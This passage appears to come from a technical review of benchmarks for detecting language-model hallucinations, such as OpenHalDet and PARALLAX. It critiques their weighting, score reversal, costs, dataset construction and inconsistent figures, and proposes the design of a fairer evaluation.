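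How OpenHalDet weights the samples could also matter. It converts each sample's log-likelihood into a share of the total probability. If these log-likelihoods are sums over all the tokens, as the description suggests, the most probable sample can get almost all the weight. Suppose five samples all differ in meaning and have log-likelihoods of −20, −23, −26, −29 and −32. The first gets 95% of the weight, and the entropy is 0.21 nats. Weighting the samples equally would give ln 5, or 1.61 nats, the maximum for five samples. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem by adjusting for length or by counting answers. The 0.625 is therefore a score for one implementation on fairly long answers, and probably a poor guide to how well semantic entropy can perform.

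### Choosing the direction of a score after the test

OpenHalDet reports no AUROC below 0.5. It uses the test labels to set the direction of each score, apparently by reversing the scores of any detector that ranks right answers as riskier than wrong ones, as Orgad and colleagues did in their transfer tests.

The reversal helps weak detectors, especially on small test sets. The programming dataset HumanEval has only 33 test answers for Llama 3.2 3B. A detector that assigned scores at random would average about 0.59 there after the reversal, compared with about 0.51 on TriviaQA's 1,964 answers. Scores between 0.5 and 0.6 on the small datasets are therefore not evidence that a detector works.

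*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three detectors, including semantic entropy, gave higher risk scores to right answers than to wrong ones. A benchmark should report such reversed scores as failures instead of correcting them. Self-evaluation did best, with an AUROC of 0.688.

### The cost of a score

OpenHalDet also measured the time that detectors needed for up to 100 answers from Llama 3.2 3B on one graphics processor.

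| Detector | Extra responses per answer | Seconds per 100 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 |
| SAPLMA | 0 | 4.6 |
| Self-evaluation | 1 | 174 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | 5 | 441 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 444 |

Generating the five samples takes most of the time, so the two detectors that need them take about 100 times as long as perplexity or SAPLMA. With ten samples, as in the original semantic entropy tests, the difference would roughly double. The measurements aren't fully consistent, though. OpenHalDet lists 5.1 seconds for SAR, another detector that uses the same five samples, so that figure must leave out the time to generate them.

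The table also omits the work of labelling. SAPLMA takes little compute to run, but someone must first grade enough answers to train it, and each new model needs a new set. This is little work for a service that checks millions of answers from one model, but for a user with a few hundred questions, it could take more work than checking the answers by hand.

### Where are the detectors that reword the question?

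OpenHalDet includes no methods that reword the question, such as SAC3 or Self-Detection. *Consistency Is the Key* tests both SAC3-Q and SelfCheckGPT, but to save computation it gives SAC3-Q only two reworded questions, while SelfCheckGPT gets 20 samples. Two is the low end of the range that SAC3's developers recommend. With two comparisons, a detector can produce only a few different scores, so many answers get the same score.

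None of these comparisons includes Self-Detection. The evidence that rewording beats sampling comes mainly from the papers that introduced the two methods, which compared rewording with fairly simple self-checks. A direct test would be easy to add to OpenHalDet. Its pipeline already stores five samples per question, so it could also store the model's answers to five rewordings and apply the same comparison to both sets.

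### Answers that someone else wrote

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that many high scores come from how researchers build datasets. They tested 22 detectors with Llama 3.3 70B on six datasets, and a few of the detectors with 11 other models. In four of the datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, the tested model reads an answer supplied with the dataset instead of writing its own, an arrangement called teacher forcing.

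ChatGPT wrote most of the hallucinations in *HaluEval* (2023), following instructions about what kind of false answer to produce. These answers may differ from the true ones in style or length, and a classifier can learn that difference without detecting falsehood. Janiak and colleagues found that the false answers do tend to be longer.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu test how well a control that uses only text can detect hallucinations. It represents each answer by its word counts, giving rare words more weight, and measures how similar two such lists are. They report an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. If a detector that uses hidden states scores no higher than this control, its score could come entirely from the wording.

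However, the printed formula can't produce these results. It compares a question's false answer with the reference answer, which gives one score per question. The true and false answers would share that score and the AUROC would be about 0.5, so the control must have worked in some other way. If it compared each answer with the reference, true answers would match perfectly because they are the reference, and the control's high score would not be evidence about writing style. A more informative control would train a classifier on the text of some answers and test it on others, without showing it any references.

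The same arrangement is unfair to some detectors. The TruthfulQA test pairs each of its 817 questions with one true and one false answer. Semantic entropy gives both answers the same score, so its AUROC must be close to 0.5 even if it perfectly predicts which questions the model would get wrong. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that most established detectors fail, but near-chance scores on such datasets are partly a result of the datasets' design.

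### DRIFT on supplied and generated answers

The paper also introduces a probe called DRIFT, which averages hidden states over the answer's tokens at four layers between 60% and 85% of the way through the model. It then takes the difference between the layers in each of the six possible pairs, adds two summary numbers per pair, and fits a logistic regression to the result. For Llama 3.3 70B, the regression has 6 × (8,192 + 2) = 49,164 inputs.

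Taking differences, as DRIFT does, brought no clear benefit. Across 12 models, DRIFT averaged 0.669 on TruthfulQA and 0.879 on HaluBench, a mixed question-answering set. Joining the averaged hidden states instead gave 0.718 and 0.883, and SAPLMA scored 0.706 and 0.879.

DRIFT is more useful for showing how much the source of the answers matters. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the drop to clues in the supplied text. That is probably part of the reason, but Azaria and Mitchell's tests of SAPLMA suggest that a model's own errors are also harder to detect. The DRIFT experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Either way, 0.62 is the better estimate of how DRIFT would perform in use. The same caution applies to the near-perfect scores that Zhang and colleagues reported for SAC3-Q on answers they had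 written themselves.

DRIFT also transferred poorly. After training on HaluEval, it scored 0.725 on HaluBench but between 0.50 and 0.60 on the other four datasets. After training on HaluBench, it scored at most 0.595 on any other dataset. Some scores were worse than guessing, such as 0.307 on HaluBench after training on RAGTruth.

The paper's figures often disagree with each other, so none of them should carry much weight alone.

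| Result with Llama 3.3 70B | Main results | Elsewhere in the paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on RAGTruth | 0.78 | the text says that no method exceeds 0.57 |
| DRIFT on HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.91 in the checks, 0.64 in the transfer test |
| DRIFT on the medical dataset | 0.55 | 0.89 in the checks, 0.40 in the transfer test |
| DRIFT on HaluBench | 0.91 | 0.80 in the transfer test |
| Text control on HaluBench | 0.77 | about 0.50 in a diagram |

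The probe that scores 0.78 measures how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. The last row matters for the paper's argument because Hussain and Kantarcioglu present HaluBench as a dataset without text clues. If the control's score of 0.77 there is correct, part of the 0.91 may come from the wording too.

### Conflicting results on RAGTruth

RAGTruth tests for unfaithfulness when models answer questions or summarize from supplied documents. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that SAPLMA performed at chance on it and call the benchmark unsolved. In OpenHalDet, SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on RAGTruth, depending on the model.

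PARALLAX and OpenHalDet differ in who wrote the responses. The original collection, *RAGTruth* (2024), has nearly 18,000 responses that people checked by hand. According to *LUMINA* (2025), they come from six models: three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. PARALLAX uses the human labels, which apply only to these responses. Llama 3.3 70B didn't write any of them, so PARALLAX's probes must have read that model's hidden states while it processed text from other models. OpenHalDet takes only the prompts and documents, has each tested model write its own response, and labels it with GPT-4o-mini.

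A probe can work on a model that did not write the text. Rathmayr and colleagues also read the hidden states of other models as they processed the original RAGTruth responses, and these probes did very well.

| Test | Who wrote the responses | Labels | Responses used for training | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PARALLAX, SAPLMA | other models | human | about 400 | 0.46 |
| PARALLAX, DRIFT | other models | human | about 400 | 0.47 |
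| OpenHalDet, SAPLMA | the probed model | GPT-4o-mini | 60% of the dataset | 0.70–0.78 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | other models | human | 15,090 | 0.88–0.89 |

Authorship therefore can't explain the chance-level result, and the number of training examples is a more likely cause. PARALLAX trained on 400 of its 500 RAGTruth responses, while DRIFT has 49,164 inputs. Rathmayr and colleagues had nearly 40 times as many responses as PARALLAX and still had to guard against overfitting. A fault in PARALLAX's processing is also possible, given its other inconsistencies. Training the same probe on 400, 2,000 and 15,000 of the original responses would show how much the number of examples matters.

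### What a fair test needs

A fair test of hallucination detectors should have the target model write its own answers, since detectors judge such answers in use. The questions should require facts from the model's training, without supplied documents, and refusals should form a separate category. GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model can grade the answers if people also check a random sample. The sample must be random because error rates measured on hand-picked disagreements can't be used to correct the results for the whole test.

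The comparison should include three simple baselines: the answer's length, a text classifier that reads only the question, and a text classifier that reads both the question and the answer. A probe that can't beat the last of these gives no evidence that hidden states help. For each trained detector, researchers should report results on new questions from its training dataset and on a dataset it wasn't trained on, along with the number of labelled answers it used. Before looking at the test labels, they should decide whether high or low values of each score indicate a hallucination.

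Detectors that generate extra answers should be compared using the same number of them. With ten per question, one could compare ten sampled answers to the original question, one answer to each of ten rewordings, and five answers each from the target model and a verifier, using the same method to judge equivalence. This would show whether rewording or a verifier helps beyond supplying more answers. The comparison should also count the model calls used to write and filter the rewordings.

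The test set also has to be large enough to tell good detectors apart. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is as large as many of the differences between detectors in these benchmarks. With 500 of each, the standard error is about 0.014.

Finally, the results should report persistent errors separately. These are the wrong answers that stay the same across the ten samples and ten rewordings, so the existing data already identify them. One could then compare them with equally stable right answers. Self-consistency and rewording would score 0.5 on this comparison because they rely on changes in the answer, so any higher score from a verifier or a probe would measure what it adds where those methods fail.
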